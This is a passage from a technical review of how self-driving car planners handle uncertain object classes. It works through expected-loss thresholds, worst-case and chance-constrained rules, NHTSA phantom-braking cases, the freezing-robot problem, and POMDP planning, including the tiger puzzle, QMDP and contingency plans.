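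SIGMA uses class uncertainty only to flag objects that may need a closer look. It then uses uncertainty about their positions to calculate the gain from looking closer. On a test set with new kinds of unfamiliar objects, the confidence threshold flagged only 61 percent of them, and it would miss any object with a confident wrong label. The gain also includes how much the car could benefit from relaxing a cautious plan, so a low value doesn't mean that an object is harmless. Chen and colleagues didn't sample different classes, but a similar calculation could compare the car's plan if the object is a cyclist with its plan if the object is a pedestrian.

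### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares ways of handling a changing label while a car is driving. The Tokyo data has natural class probabilities, but it is recorded, so the scene can't change when the car makes a different decision. nuPlan simulates responses to the car but has no class probabilities. Copying recorded probabilities into nuPlan would only partly solve the problem, because a classifier's output depends on distance and viewing angle, which change when the car brakes. The simulator would have to generate new sensor data at each step and run a real classifier on it. Shah and colleagues propose adding a perception system to nuPlan for training, which would be a useful start.

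The experiment should keep the classifier, predictor and planner as similar as possible and compare four versions:

- A reset version discards an object's history when its top label changes.
- A smoothing version keeps the history and passes on a steadied label.
- A belief version keeps the history and passes on class probabilities that it updates over time.
- A control version keeps the history but passes on the latest top label.

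Comparing the control with the reset version would show how much the history matters, and comparing it with the belief version would show how much the probabilities help. Researchers should report the results separately for each kind of road user, since an average could hide worse predictions for pedestrians.

The experiment would also need about five times as many scenarios to reliably detect a difference of 0.08, if its error bars were like those in the 3-second nuPlan test. Only about 2 percent of the objects in Lyft's data switched labels, so the researchers would have to look for scenes where a switch happens near the car's path. They would also need ordinary scenes to count how often each version brakes for no reason.

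## Choosing one action from several hypotheses

A planner that receives class probabilities still has to choose one action. The car either slows down or keeps its speed, whatever the object turns out to be. Choosing the action that suits the most probable class is a poor rule when some mistakes are much more harmful than others. Slowing for another car that stays in its lane wastes a few seconds, but failing to slow for someone who walks into the road can kill them. The planner may therefore need to slow down even when the object has a 90 percent chance of being a car and only an 8 percent chance of being a person.

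### Expected loss

Expected loss is the cost of an action averaged over the hypotheses, each weighted by its probability. For an action a,

expected loss of a = Σ P(h) × (cost of a if h is true),

where the sum covers every hypothesis h. The planner chooses the action with the lowest expected loss.

With two actions, the comparison reduces to a threshold. Suppose an object will cross the car's path with probability p. If the car continues, a crossing leads to a collision that costs C. If the car slows, it avoids the collision but always pays a smaller cost s for the delay and discomfort. The expected losses are p × C for continuing and s for slowing, so slowing is better when

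p × C > s, or p > s / C.

If a collision costs 1,000 and slowing costs 1, the car should slow whenever the chance of a crossing exceeds 0.1 percent.

In the earlier five-label example, the belief after "vehicle" and "other" was about 90 percent car, 8 percent person pushing a bicycle and 1 percent cyclist. Suppose that 1 percent of such cars, 50 percent of such people and 5 percent of such cyclists would cross the car's path (again, invented figures). The chance of a crossing is then

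0.903 × 0.01 + 0.084 × 0.50 + 0.014 × 0.05 = 0.052.

About four fifths of that chance comes from the person pushing a bicycle. If a collision has a loss of 1,000, continuing has an expected loss of 52 and slowing has a loss of 1, so the car should slow even though "car" is by far the most probable class. Continuing becomes the better choice only if the loss from a collision is less than 1 / 0.052, or about 19 times the loss from slowing.

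At a collision cost of 1,000, however, a planner that treated the object as definitely a car would slow too, because 1 percent of 1,000 is 10. It would continue only if a collision cost less than 100 times as much as slowing, so the two planners disagree only when the ratio is between 19 and 100. Ratios that low can arise when the avoiding action has a high cost. For example, if only an emergency stop with a cost of 20 can prevent the collision, the ratio is 50, and the planner that uses the whole belief stops while the one that uses only the label continues.

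The threshold can also make the action unstable. The table follows the same object through all five labels.

| After the label | Most probable class | Chance of a crossing | Collision cost above which slowing is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Car | 1.9% | 52 |
| Other | Car | 5.2% | 19 |
| Vehicle | Car | 2.5% | 40 |
| Other | Car | 7.5% | 13 |
| Bicycle | Person pushing a bicycle | 34% | 3 |

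If a collision is treated as 30 times as bad as slowing, the planner continues, slows, continues and slows again, even though "car" stays the most probable class. Keeping a probability for each class doesn't prevent this, because the chance of a crossing keeps rising above and falling below the 3.3 percent threshold. A planner can reduce the switching by applying hysteresis to the action, for example by setting a lower threshold for speeding up again than for slowing down.

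### Worst cases and probability limits

Expected loss depends on probabilities that may be wrong. A worst-case planner ignores these probabilities and chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It would slow for the object in the example, but it would also slow if the chance of a crossing were one in a billion. A milder version assumes the object belongs to the worst class but still uses that class's chance of crossing. The rules give very different thresholds when applied to the belief after the second label.

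| Rule | Chance of a crossing that it uses | Collision cost above which slowing is better |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable class only | 1% | 100 |
| Expected loss | 5.2% | 19 |
| Worst class only | 50% | 2 |
| Worst outcome | 100% | 1 |

*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction and Application in Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares three such rules in one planner. Its hypotheses are four possible motion patterns for each road user, rather than classes. For each pattern, the planner multiplied the probability of a collision by its harm, which depended on the masses, relative speed and angle. The three rules scored a path by the probability-weighted average risk, the risk from the most likely pattern, or the highest risk from any pattern. Shao and colleagues tested the rules with their own predictor and with Trajectron++, on about 400 scenarios.

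| Predictor | Rule | Runs with a collision | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | Most likely pattern | 14.3% | 5.67 |
| Their own | Weighted average | 14.1% | 5.67 |
| Their own | Worst pattern | 12.5% | 5.80 |
| Trajectron++ | Most likely pattern | 25.8% | 5.70 |
| Trajectron++ | Weighted average | 25.3% | 5.56 |
| Trajectron++ | Worst pattern | 19.5% | 5.60 |

Using the weighted average barely improved on using only the most likely pattern. With the paper's own predictor, the difference was about one scenario. The worst-pattern rule did better with both predictors, and the car was no slower than with the weighted average. This is some evidence against choosing actions by expected loss, at least when the probabilities come from a learned predictor. If the predictor gives a dangerous pattern too little weight, the average understates the danger, a problem the worst-pattern rule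 avoids.

But "worst" here meant the worst of only four learned patterns, and the planner still balanced the resulting risk against progress. A rule that considered every physically possible movement would have been much more cautious. The advantage also disappeared in a larger version with five prediction networks. Taking the worst pattern from each network and averaging across the networks led to collisions in 7.8 percent of runs, compared with 8.3 percent when using the worst network, a difference of about two scenarios.

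A third approach, called a chance constraint, sets a limit on the probability of a collision and chooses the best action within it. With a limit of 1 percent, the car in the example must slow, because continuing carries a 5.2 percent risk, but with a limit of 10 percent it may continue. When slowing removes all the risk, a 1 percent limit gives the same choice as expected loss with a collision cost of 100. The two approaches differ when collisions vary in severity, because a scrape at walking speed counts the same under a simple limit as an impact at 40 mph. Small risks also accumulate. A car that accepted a 1 percent risk in each of 100 independent encounters would have a 63 percent chance of at least one collision.

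Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments*, applied such a limit to a simulated car turning left at a junction. The car can brake at 4 or 2 m/s², hold its speed or accelerate at 2 m/s². Its planner works as follows:

1. Before the drive, a program calculates the probability of getting through safely for each action in about 23 million combinations of positions and speeds.
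2. During the drive, the planner excludes every action whose probability of success is below a chosen limit.
3. A learned policy chooses among the remaining actions to reach the goal quickly.
4. If no action meets the limit, the planner takes the safest one available.

The last step matters because a limit alone gives no instruction when every action is too risky.

The comparison included a hand-written rule close to worst-case planning, in which the car enters the junction only if it has enough time even if the approaching car accelerates as hard as possible. This rule causes no collisions with perfect sensing, but the learned policies crossed about twice as fast in a steady stream of cars and pedestrians. The learned policy with the probability limit was nearly as fast as the one without it and much safer. In a test with a hidden approaching car, the policy with the limit had no collisions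 in 10,000 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000.

When there are many road users, the planner considers one car and one pedestrian at a time and uses the lowest probability of success. Bouton and colleagues warn that taking the minimum could make the car too cautious in crowds. Taking the minimum can also understate the risk. If each of ten pedestrians independently poses a 1 percent risk, the lowest probability of success is 99 percent, but the chance of avoiding all ten is about 90 percent.

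### Scoring the label and the estimate together

Some systems have to report a class and a position before anything chooses an action. The aircraft tracker of Li and Jing chooses the two together by expected cost, an approach called joint decision and estimation. Leaving out the penalty for missed objects, the cost of reporting class i is

cost of i = Σⱼ P(j) × (α × cᵢⱼ + β × εᵢⱼ),

where cᵢⱼ is the cost of reporting i when the true class is j, and εᵢⱼ is the expected squared position error in that case. The weights α and β put the two kinds of error on the same scale.

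A simplified version of the earlier example of an object in the next lane shows the effect. The belief was 30 percent person pushing a bicycle and 70 percent car, and the two filters placed the object 0.55 metres apart, so using the wrong filter's position gives a squared error of 0.30. Suppose that reporting a person as a car costs 20, reporting a car as a person costs 1, and both weights are 1. Ignoring the uncertainty within each filter, the expected costs are

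0.30 × (20 + 0.30) = 6.1 for "car", and
0.70 × (1 + 0.30) = 0.9 for "person".

The system reports a person, although a car is more than twice as likely. If β rises to 100, making an accurate position more important, each wrong position has a penalty of 30. The total penalties for the same object become 15 for "car" and 22 for "person", so the system reports a car.

Designers therefore need to choose the weights as carefully as the motion models. To keep the tracker from dropping objects, Li and Jing suggest setting the penalty for miscounting at least as high as the largest combined penalty for misclassifying and mislocating a target. They suggest raising it further when the tracker would still estimate that the target probably exists after a missed detection.

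The method has a more basic limitation for a car because it chooses the best report, while the harm from a wrong report depends on how the car responds. Mistaking a person for another car is harmless if the car would slow for both, but could be fatal if it would slow only for a person. If one planner can use the full belief, it can score the actions directly instead of guessing that harm.

### Needless braking and the freezing robot

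All of these rules can make a car react to hazards that almost never occur. Suppose a car passes 500 people on the pavement in an hour, and its software gives each a 0.2 percent chance of stepping out. With a threshold of 0.1 percent, the car slows for all 500, even though on average only one would step out. Passengers would soon stop using such a car, and drivers behind might run into it.

Investigations by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) show that needless braking is a real problem but that its consequences vary widely. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers "phantom braking" in about 695,000 Teslas while adaptive cruise control or a more advanced driving system was on. The agency counted 25,900 reports and no crashes. Typically, a car traveling at highway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, and the driver pressed the accelerator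 to override the braking. This often happened in sunshine with shadows on the road. Reports fell to 19 in 2025, after Tesla changed the software. NHTSA closed the case in June 2026, citing the low demonstrated hazard, but did not rule out a defect.

NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers an estimated 250,000 Daimler trucks whose emergency braking may misidentify an object and stop the vehicle unexpectedly. Of 347 reports, 24 involved a crash and one involved a death. Daimler said most false activations were very brief and reduced the truck's speed by about 5 mph. In a separate investigation of Honda CR-Vs and Accords, NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may have been related to false emergency braking.

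These figures show that a planner can't treat braking as risk-free, but they can't be used to calculate the risk per false alarm, because many drivers never report a brief slowdown and a crash makes a report more likely. NHTSA also noticed that Tesla complaints rose with news coverage. Design seems to affect the false alarm rate, since Daimler trucks with a different supplier's braking system had significantly fewer claims. The investigation summary doesn't show whether that system also missed more real obstacles.

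Regulators face the same conflict. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires cars to avoid contact with vehicles and pedestrians in its tests and addresses false activation separately. In November 2026, the agency proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031 and asked for data on false braking (NHTSA, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a road-safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

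Robots that move through crowds have a more extreme version of the problem. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem, in which a planner in a sufficiently complex scene decides that every path forward is unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary evasive movements. One cause is that predictions become less certain with time. If the estimate of a person's velocity has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, their predicted position after four seconds has a standard deviation of 2 metres. The 95 percent range for that position is then about 8 metres wide, so the ranges for a few people can cover a whole room.

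Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, shows that a robot can get stuck even with perfect forecasts of each person's path. If several people walk towards it shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap, although in reality they would usually make room. A planner that predicts each person's path separately from the robot's does not account for this.

Trautman tested a planner that accounts for cooperation as part of a study of 488 runs in a university dining hall at busy times. At densities approaching one person per square metre, it performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Excessive caution was therefore unsafe too, and in one run a robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

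This result weakens the objection to keeping several hypotheses, because the robot froze partly because it lacked the hypothesis that people would make room for it. But a car can't rely on that hypothesis as much as a slow indoor robot can. A pedestrian who hasn't noticed the car won't make room for it, and at 45 mph the car has little time to detect whether the pedestrian will move.

Later work avoids freezing in other ways. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where the robot is likely to get stuck and steers it around that area with a limited change of direction, which reduced freezing by more than 80 percent in difficult scenes. The robot in *L2B* (2020) can address pedestrians to clear a path. Both methods change the available actions instead of ignoring the risk.

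### Graded and reversible actions

Needless braking is most costly when the only choices are to continue or to brake hard. Suppose the car can also ease off. Easing off costs 1 and prevents 80 percent of collisions, while hard braking costs 20 and prevents 99 percent. With a collision cost of 1,000, the expected losses are

1,000p for continuing,
1 + 200p for easing off, and
20 + 10p for hard braking.

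Easing off is better than continuing when the chance of a crossing exceeds 0.125 percent, and hard braking is better than easing off when it exceeds 10 percent. In the five-label example, the car would ease off after each of the first four labels and brake hard only after "bicycle", when the chance reaches 34 percent. The car responds mildly to doubtful evidence and no longer switches back and forth between actions.

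Easing off is also easy to reverse. Braking at 2 m/s² for half a second slows a car from 45 mph to about 43 mph. The driver behind may hardly notice if the object turns out to be a parked car. If it is a person, the car has more time, and under Uber's old braking limits it would need about 3.5 metres less to stop. Uber's action suppression at Tempe instead withheld braking entirely.

The planner can also include the danger of a false alarm in the cost of braking. Suppose a truck is following so closely that braking carries a 2 percent chance of a rear-end crash that costs 500. This raises the cost of braking from 1 to 1 + 0.02 × 500 = 11, and the threshold from 0.1 to 1.1 percent. If the road behind is empty, the threshold stays at 0.1 percent. A fixed threshold would be too low with the truck behind or too high without it.

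These replies answer much of the objection, but not all of it. A car that eases off for each of 500 pedestrians is still slow. Gentle braking also helps only if the system detects the hazard early. With one second left, the car may have no mild action that prevents the collision, and the planner must choose between a hard stop that may be needless and an impact that may kill someone. Somebody has to decide before the car drives how much worse the impact would be than the needless stop, because that is a value judgement that no sensor can measure.

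### Checks that need no label

A safety check that doesn't use labels can also limit the harm from a wrong label. The simplest such check treats anything solid as an obstacle, but it still has to assume how the object will move. Uber's assumption that unidentified objects stay still failed at Tempe. Assuming that an object keeps its measured velocity would have worked there, but it fails for someone who is standing still and then steps out. The check may also stop the car for harmless things, such as a plastic bag or a cloud of steam that the sensors mistake for a solid object.

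Occupancy maps flicker too, even though they don't require the system to decide where an object begins and ends. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a pedestrian partly hidden by a tree vanishes from the map for a frame. They list sensor noise, obstructed views, limits of the model and the choice of threshold among the causes. Marking a cell as full at a lower probability keeps the pedestrian on the map but also adds obstacles that don't exist, which is the same trade-off as before. A basic map also shows only what is full now, so to plan three seconds ahead, the car must estimate how each occupied area will move.

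A reachable set requires the weakest assumption about motion. It contains every position an object could reach within a given time, subject only to limits on its speed or acceleration. For example, a person who can walk at up to 2 m/s could be anywhere within 2 metres after one second and within 6 metres after three. If the car's planned path stays clear of the set, no movement within those limits can cause a collision.

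The guarantee becomes expensive at higher speeds. Suppose a person beside the road could start walking towards the car's path at 2 m/s at any moment. The car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². It is safe if it can either stop before reaching the person or get past before they enter its path. Ignoring the length of the car, one of these is always possible only if the person needs at least

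0.5 + v / (2 × 7) seconds

to reach the path, where v is the car's speed in m/s. At 45 mph (20.1 m/s), that is 1.9 seconds, so the car would have to slow for anyone within about 4 metres of its path. For someone only 2 metres away, it would have to slow to 7 m/s, or 16 mph. Human drivers pass pedestrians faster and closer than this all the time, relying on the fact that people rarely step out without looking.

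Without a label, the check must also allow for the fastest object that might be there. If the person could be a cyclist capable of 8 m/s, the 4 metres become 15. Assigning a probability to each class can tighten these limits, but the check then depends partly on the classifier again. One compromise is to use the measured speed and an acceleration limit generous enough that it should cover any road user.

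The car's own motion also limits its choices, so a planner can't consider only other road users. Trautman describes work on "inevitable collision states", from which a robot will hit something whatever it does. To avoid them, a planner has to consider the robot's dynamics, how its surroundings move, and a long enough period ahead. Looking further ahead is difficult with the reachable set, because the set grows with every extra second.

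Independent emergency braking does the opposite and predicts only a second or two ahead. By then, most possible futures have been ruled out, so the system can wait for strong evidence before it brakes hard. However, braking this late may reduce the speed of an impact without preventing it. According to NHTSA's Tesla investigation, the cars' emergency braking keeps monitoring the road whether or not the driving system is on. Uber, in contrast, had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking. Some of these systems still use labels. The Volvo system recognized pedestrians and cyclists, and the suspected fault in the Daimler trucks was a misidentified object.

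Emergency braking also has trouble in conditions like those at Tempe. In preliminary tests of 2025 models, NHTSA found that the systems don't consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light.

A second system reduces missed hazards most when its errors are independent of the first one's. If the main system misses 1 percent of hazards and the backup independently misses 5 percent, together they would miss 0.05 percent. If both use the same camera and glare blinds it, the backup adds nothing. A second system also increases false alarms, because either system can brake the car. If each brakes needlessly once in 10,000 miles and they rarely do so at the same moment, the car brakes needlessly about twice in that distance.

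## Planning with a belief instead of a single state

A car chooses what to do several times a second, and each action affects how much information it will have at the next choice. Comparing expected losses ignores this because it treats each choice as the last. Slowing slightly gives the classifier more frames before the last moment to brake, and moving half a metre sideways may reveal what is behind a van. A planner that accounts for these effects can accept a small loss now in return for better information later.

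The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which came from operations research. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explain it with a small puzzle about a tiger behind a door. The table lists the parts of a POMDP for that puzzle and for a car.

| Part | Tiger puzzle | Car approaching an unclear object |
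|---|---|---|
| States | Tiger on the left or on the right | The object's class, position and motion |
| Actions | Listen, open the left door, open the right door | Speed up, hold speed, ease off, brake |
| Transition probabilities (T) | Listening changes nothing; opening a door starts a new round | How road users move and react to the car |
| Rewards (R) | −1 for listening, +10 for the right door, −100 for the tiger's | Progress, minus discomfort and collisions |
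| Observations | A sound from the left or the right | Detections and labels |
| Observation probabilities (O) | The sound comes from the correct side 85% of the time | The classifier's confusion matrix |

The system never observes the state directly, so it keeps a belief b. After taking action a and receiving observation o, it calculates the new probability of each state s′:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s) / P(o | b, a).

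This is the Bayes filter with the system's own action included in both the prediction step (the sum) and the likelihood (O). If the model is correct, the belief contains everything in the history that matters for later decisions, so the planner can discard the old labels.

The value of a belief is the total reward that the system can expect if it acts as well as possible from then on:

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) × R(s, a) + γ × Σₒ P(o | b, a) × V(b′) ].

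The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The sum over observations accounts for the value of information, because an action is worth more if what it reveals leads to beliefs that allow good choices. Looking and asking are ordinary actions in the model. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that every action can both change the world and provide information.

### Listening for the tiger

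In the puzzle, one door hides a tiger and the other a reward. With no information, opening either door has an expected reward of ½ × 10 + ½ × (−100) = −45. One sound from the left raises the probability that the tiger is there to 85 percent, and opening the right-hand door is then worth

0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−100) = −6.5.

If the next sound also comes from the left, the probability rises to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or 97 percent.

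| Sounds so far | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | −45 |
| Left | 85% | −6.5 |
| Left, left | 97% | +6.7 |
| Left, right | 50% | −45 |
| Left, right, left | 85% | −6.5 |

Two conflicting sounds cancel out and return the belief to 50 percent. A controller that used only the latest sound would assign an 85 percent probability to the tiger being on the right, which is the same mistake a car makes when it acts only on the latest label.

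The value function explains why the agent should pay to listen after the first sound. Suppose it has two actions left, without discounting. If it listens again, the new sound agrees with the old one with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, and opening a door is then worth 6.7. Otherwise the belief returns to 50 percent, and the best last action is to listen at a cost of 1. The total is

−1 + 0.745 × 6.7 + 0.255 × (−1) = 3.7.

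Opening the door immediately would be worth −6.5, followed by another −1 because a new round would begin. Listening earns no reward by itself, but here it is worth about 11 points more than opening.

Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy over a long series of rounds is to listen until one side leads by two sounds, then open the other door. A program can follow this rule by keeping a count, without storing any probabilities. The rule resembles the counters in defibrillators, except that its threshold comes from the penalties and the accuracy of the sounds.

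When accuracy dropped from 85 to 65 percent, the required lead rose from two to five, which takes about 15 sounds on average to reach, compared with 2.7 before. The right amount of evidence also depends on what else the agent could do with its time. If it could open only one door and future rewards kept their full value, waiting for a lead of three would earn 5.2 on average, against 4.0 for a lead of two. But in a series of rounds, the extra listening delays the next reward.

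### Three controllers

Calculating V exactly is usually too slow, so engineers often start from an easier problem in which the system can always see the true state. The solution gives a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s and then acting optimally with full knowledge of the state. A controller can use these values in two simple ways.

The most-likely-state controller finds the state with the highest probability and takes the best action for it. In the tiger puzzle it never listens, because it acts as if it already knows where the tiger is. It opens a door at random in every round and loses an average of 45 points per round.

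QMDP averages the values over the belief and chooses the action with the highest

Σₛ b(s) × Q(s, a).

This takes the risk of the tiger into account. In the original puzzle, QMDP listens until the probability passes 90 percent, which requires a lead of two, so it behaves exactly like the best policy. But its calculation assumes that the tiger's position will become known after the next action, whatever that action is, so it gives listening no credit for the information it provides. QMDP chooses to listen only because listening avoids the tiger in the meantime with the smallest penalty.

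The problem appears if the agent can also wait, which loses no points and reveals nothing. QMDP values both waiting and listening as if the tiger's position will be known afterward, so it waits to save the one point that listening would lose. The belief stays at 50 percent, so QMDP keeps waiting at every later step. A planner that uses the full value function listens, because it calculates that waiting will leave the belief unchanged.

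| Controller | Original puzzle | With free waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely state | Opens a door at random | Opens a door at random |
| QMDP | Listens until one side leads by two | Waits forever and earns nothing |
| Planning over beliefs | Listens until one side leads by two | Listens until one side leads by two and earns about 4 points a round |

Even without the waiting action, QMDP can act too early. At 65 percent accuracy, it reaches its 90 percent threshold with a lead of four sounds instead of five, so it meets the tiger in 7.8 percent of rounds instead of 4.3 percent.

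The same error can occur on a road. Suppose a van partly hides an object that has a 5.2 percent chance of crossing the car's path, as in the earlier example. The penalty is 1,000 for a collision, 20 for a full stop, and 1 for moving half a metre sideways. Moving gives the car a clear view, while staying in position does not improve the view. The car has time for one such move before it must decide whether to stop.

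If it moves sideways, it has to stop only when someone is really crossing, so the expected cost is 1 + 0.052 × 20 = 2.0. If it stays where it is, it will still be uncertain at the deadline and should stop, at a cost of 20. Planning over beliefs therefore chooses the sideways move. QMDP assumes the truth will be clear either way, so it calculates a cost of only 0.052 × 20 = 1.0 for staying. A QMDP planner therefore stays, and then has to make a stop that is needless about 95 percent of the time.

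Bouton and colleagues knew of this weakness when they chose QMDP for their simulated left turn. They argue that a car approaching a junction gets a better view as it moves towards its goal, so the planner doesn't need a separate reward for gathering information. QMDP seemed good enough in their experiments, where the simulated sensors missed 10 percent of visible road users and sometimes reported ones that did not exist. The argument is weaker for a cyclist riding straight towards the sensor, who may look like a pedestrian in every frame unless the car or the cyclist changes direction.

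Their system also assumed perfect data association, meaning each road user kept the same identity number throughout. So the belief had to account for noisy positions and missed detections, but not for tracks that broke when the label changed.

### Finding the way with an uncertain position

Much of the early work on these controllers concerned robots that had a map but not their exact position on it. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the belief update with a corridor of four squares. The robot can detect only whether it is in the goal square, the third from the left. It starts in one of the other three squares with equal probability and tries to move right. It moves right 90 percent of the time and left otherwise, unless a wall at the end of the corridor blocks it.

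| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Goal | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 0% | 33% |
| After one move right without seeing the goal | 10% | 45% | 0% | 45% |
| After another such move | 10% | 16% | 0% | 74% |

The robot received the same uninformative observation each time, but its belief changed because a robot in square 2 would probably have reached the goal. A controller that used only the current observation would have to take the same action in all three squares.

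*Acting under Uncertainty* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Kurien, 1996) formulates mobile-robot navigation as a POMDP. Calculating the best policy was generally impractical, so the paper compares several simpler control strategies in simulation and on a real robot.

*Parametric POMDPs for Planning in Continuous State Spaces*, a thesis on robot navigation, reviews such strategies. Probably the most widely used one plans as if the most likely position were correct and replans if that position drifts too far from the expected path. This works well when the belief is compact and its peak is close to the truth, but badly when a robot may be in the same corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, an example from Kaelbling and colleagues.

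Some strategies let a robot seek information without solving the full POMDP. One, called action entropy, measures how uncertain the robot is about which action is best. If that uncertainty is high, the robot takes the action that should most reduce the uncertainty in its belief over the next step. Otherwise, it heads for its goal. This rightly ignores uncertainty that wouldn't change the action. In another strategy, coastal navigation, the robot plans a path that may be longer but passes places where it can locate itself well.

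The thesis criticises both for relying on a designer to decide how much certainty is worth, when that value changes from moment to moment. They also can't plan a long sequence of actions around how the belief will change. A car that used action entropy could have a similar problem, since it might slow down to look even when the next step was too short to reveal anything useful.

### Changing lanes among unknown drivers

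Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, tested how much planning over beliefs helps on a simulated freeway. The car had to move from the rightmost of four lanes to the leftmost within 1,000 metres, among up to ten other vehicles. It had exact data on every vehicle's position and speed, but not on each driver's style, which was described by eight numbers such as preferred speed, following distance and politeness towards other drivers when changing lanes.

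For the planners that learned about the drivers, the system represented its belief about each car with up to 5,000 sampled guesses, called particles. Every 0.75 seconds, it used each particle to predict what the driver would do and gave more weight to particles whose predictions were close to the car's actual movement. If a particle predicted the wrong lane, the system cut its weight to 5 percent of what it would otherwise have been.

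All five planners used the same basic search method but differed in their assumptions about the other drivers. For comparison, a sixth planner had access to every driver's true style.

| Planner | Assumption about the other drivers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal drivers | Everyone has the same average style | Often reached the lane, but with many unsafe events |
| Random drivers | Each style changes at random at every step | Safe, but never reached the lane in more than 80% of runs |
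| Mean estimate | The average of the belief is each driver's true style | Usually better than the two above, but still overconfident |
| QMDP | Styles are uncertain now but known after one step | Better than the mean estimate |
| POMCPOW | Styles stay uncertain until behaviour reveals them | As good as QMDP or better |

An event counted as unsafe if any vehicle braked harder than 4 m/s² or drove slower than 15 m/s. Sunberg and Kochenderfer ran 5,000 simulations for each of several weightings of safety against success. Compared with the planners that learned nothing about individual drivers, POMCPOW typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50 percent. Testing several weightings makes this comparison stronger than testing one, because a planner can always look safer by making less progress.

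POMCPOW's advantage over QMDP depended on how the drivers' traits were related. When the traits were independent, QMDP did significantly better than the mean estimate, and POMCPOW did significantly better than QMDP. When a single "aggressiveness" value determined all eight traits, a driver's speed revealed almost everything else, and all three planners came close to the one that knew the true styles. Sunberg and Kochenderfer also note that the car didn't have to take actions that lowered its reward to gather information in this task, which reduced POMCPOW's possible advantage.

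Putting more weight on safety sometimes made the planners with poor models less safe. They drove more cautiously, so they stayed on the road longer and had more time to get into situations they couldn't predict. They still braked hard less often per kilometre.

The study then gave the planners a wrong model of the drivers. Mistaken assumptions about how traits were related did little harm. But when drivers varied up to twice as widely as modeled, performance fell, even relative to the planner that knew the true styles. For example, some drivers followed only half a second behind the car ahead when the model's minimum was one second. When drivers varied less than modeled, performance barely fell. Sunberg and Kochenderfer therefore recommend starting with a broad range of possibilities. For a car at night, that range would include a person pushing a bicycle outside a crosswalk.

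The drivers in this study were simplified and always braked in time, and the planner excluded any action that could cause a crash, so no collisions were possible. Each driver also kept the same style throughout. The study is good evidence that planning with a belief about a hidden, stable property can improve decisions, but only indirect evidence about class switching, because the planners received no labels and every observation of position was correct.

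### Contingency plans

A full POMDP solution can be written as a policy tree. The tree starts with one action and has a branch for each possible observation, and each branch leads to another action and more branches. A contingency plan is a much smaller version, with one shared first move and a separate continuation for each hypothesis. A planner can build and use one as follows:

1. It lists the plausible hypotheses and their probabilities, such as "will cross" at 10 percent and "will stay" at 90 percent.
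2. It chooses a branching time, at which it assumes that the truth will be clear.
3. It looks for a shared move up to that time and a continuation for each hypothesis. Each continuation must be safe if its hypothesis is true.
4. Among the plans that qualify, it chooses the one with the lowest cost of the shared move plus Σ P(h) × (cost of the continuation for h).
5. It carries out only the beginning of the shared move, updates its belief and plans again.

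Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and a person who may cross is 40 metres ahead. The car can brake at up to 7 m/s², which would stop it in 20² / (2 × 7) = 28.6 metres. If it becomes clear in half a second whether the person will cross, the car can hold its speed until then, because it will still have 30 metres left. If that takes a full second, holding speed would leave only 20 metres, so the car has to begin braking now. The table gives the gentlest steady braking that keeps a full stop possible.

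| Assumed time until the truth is clear | Braking during the shared move |
|---|---|
| 0.5 s | None |
| 1 s | 2.7 m/s² |
| 2 s | 4.4 m/s² |
| Never | 5.0 m/s² until the car stops |

The last row shows the plan that a cautious planner without branches would choose. A planner that acted only on the more likely hypothesis would hold its speed throughout. The contingency plan falls between these two. It delays the decision for as long as it safely can, which depends on the assumed branching time.

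QMDP is the special case in which the shared move lasts one step, so contingency plans with a fixed branching time have the same limitation. The truth is modeled as emerging at the same moment whether or not the car acts to get a better view, so an action that would reveal it sooner gets no extra value for doing so.

### If the truth never becomes clear

At ten frames a second, a branching time of half a second gives the planner five labels. With the classifier from the earlier sequential test, five matching "pedestrian" labels were enough for a decision. But if the label changes every two or three frames, the planner never gets five matching labels in a row, and the result depends on what it does without them.

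Suppose the car replans every tenth of a second, each time assuming that the truth will be clear half a second later. It holds its speed for the first frame, then has to brake a little harder with each new plan. After 0.7 seconds it is braking at 5 m/s², and after one second at almost 6, still rising towards the limit of 7. The car stops in time because every plan had to keep a stop possible, but it uses up its whole margin. After one second, stopping requires 6.6 m/s², so if the road turned out to be wet and allowed only 6, the car would hit the person. Steady braking at 5 m/s² from the start would have avoided this.

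The outcome is worse if the planner follows the more likely branch once the branching time arrives. By then the car has travelled 10 metres and is 30 metres from the person, only 1.4 metres more than it needs to stop. It covers those 1.4 metres in 0.07 seconds, so if the latest label favours "will stay" for a single frame, the car holds its speed for another tenth of a second and can no longer stop in time.

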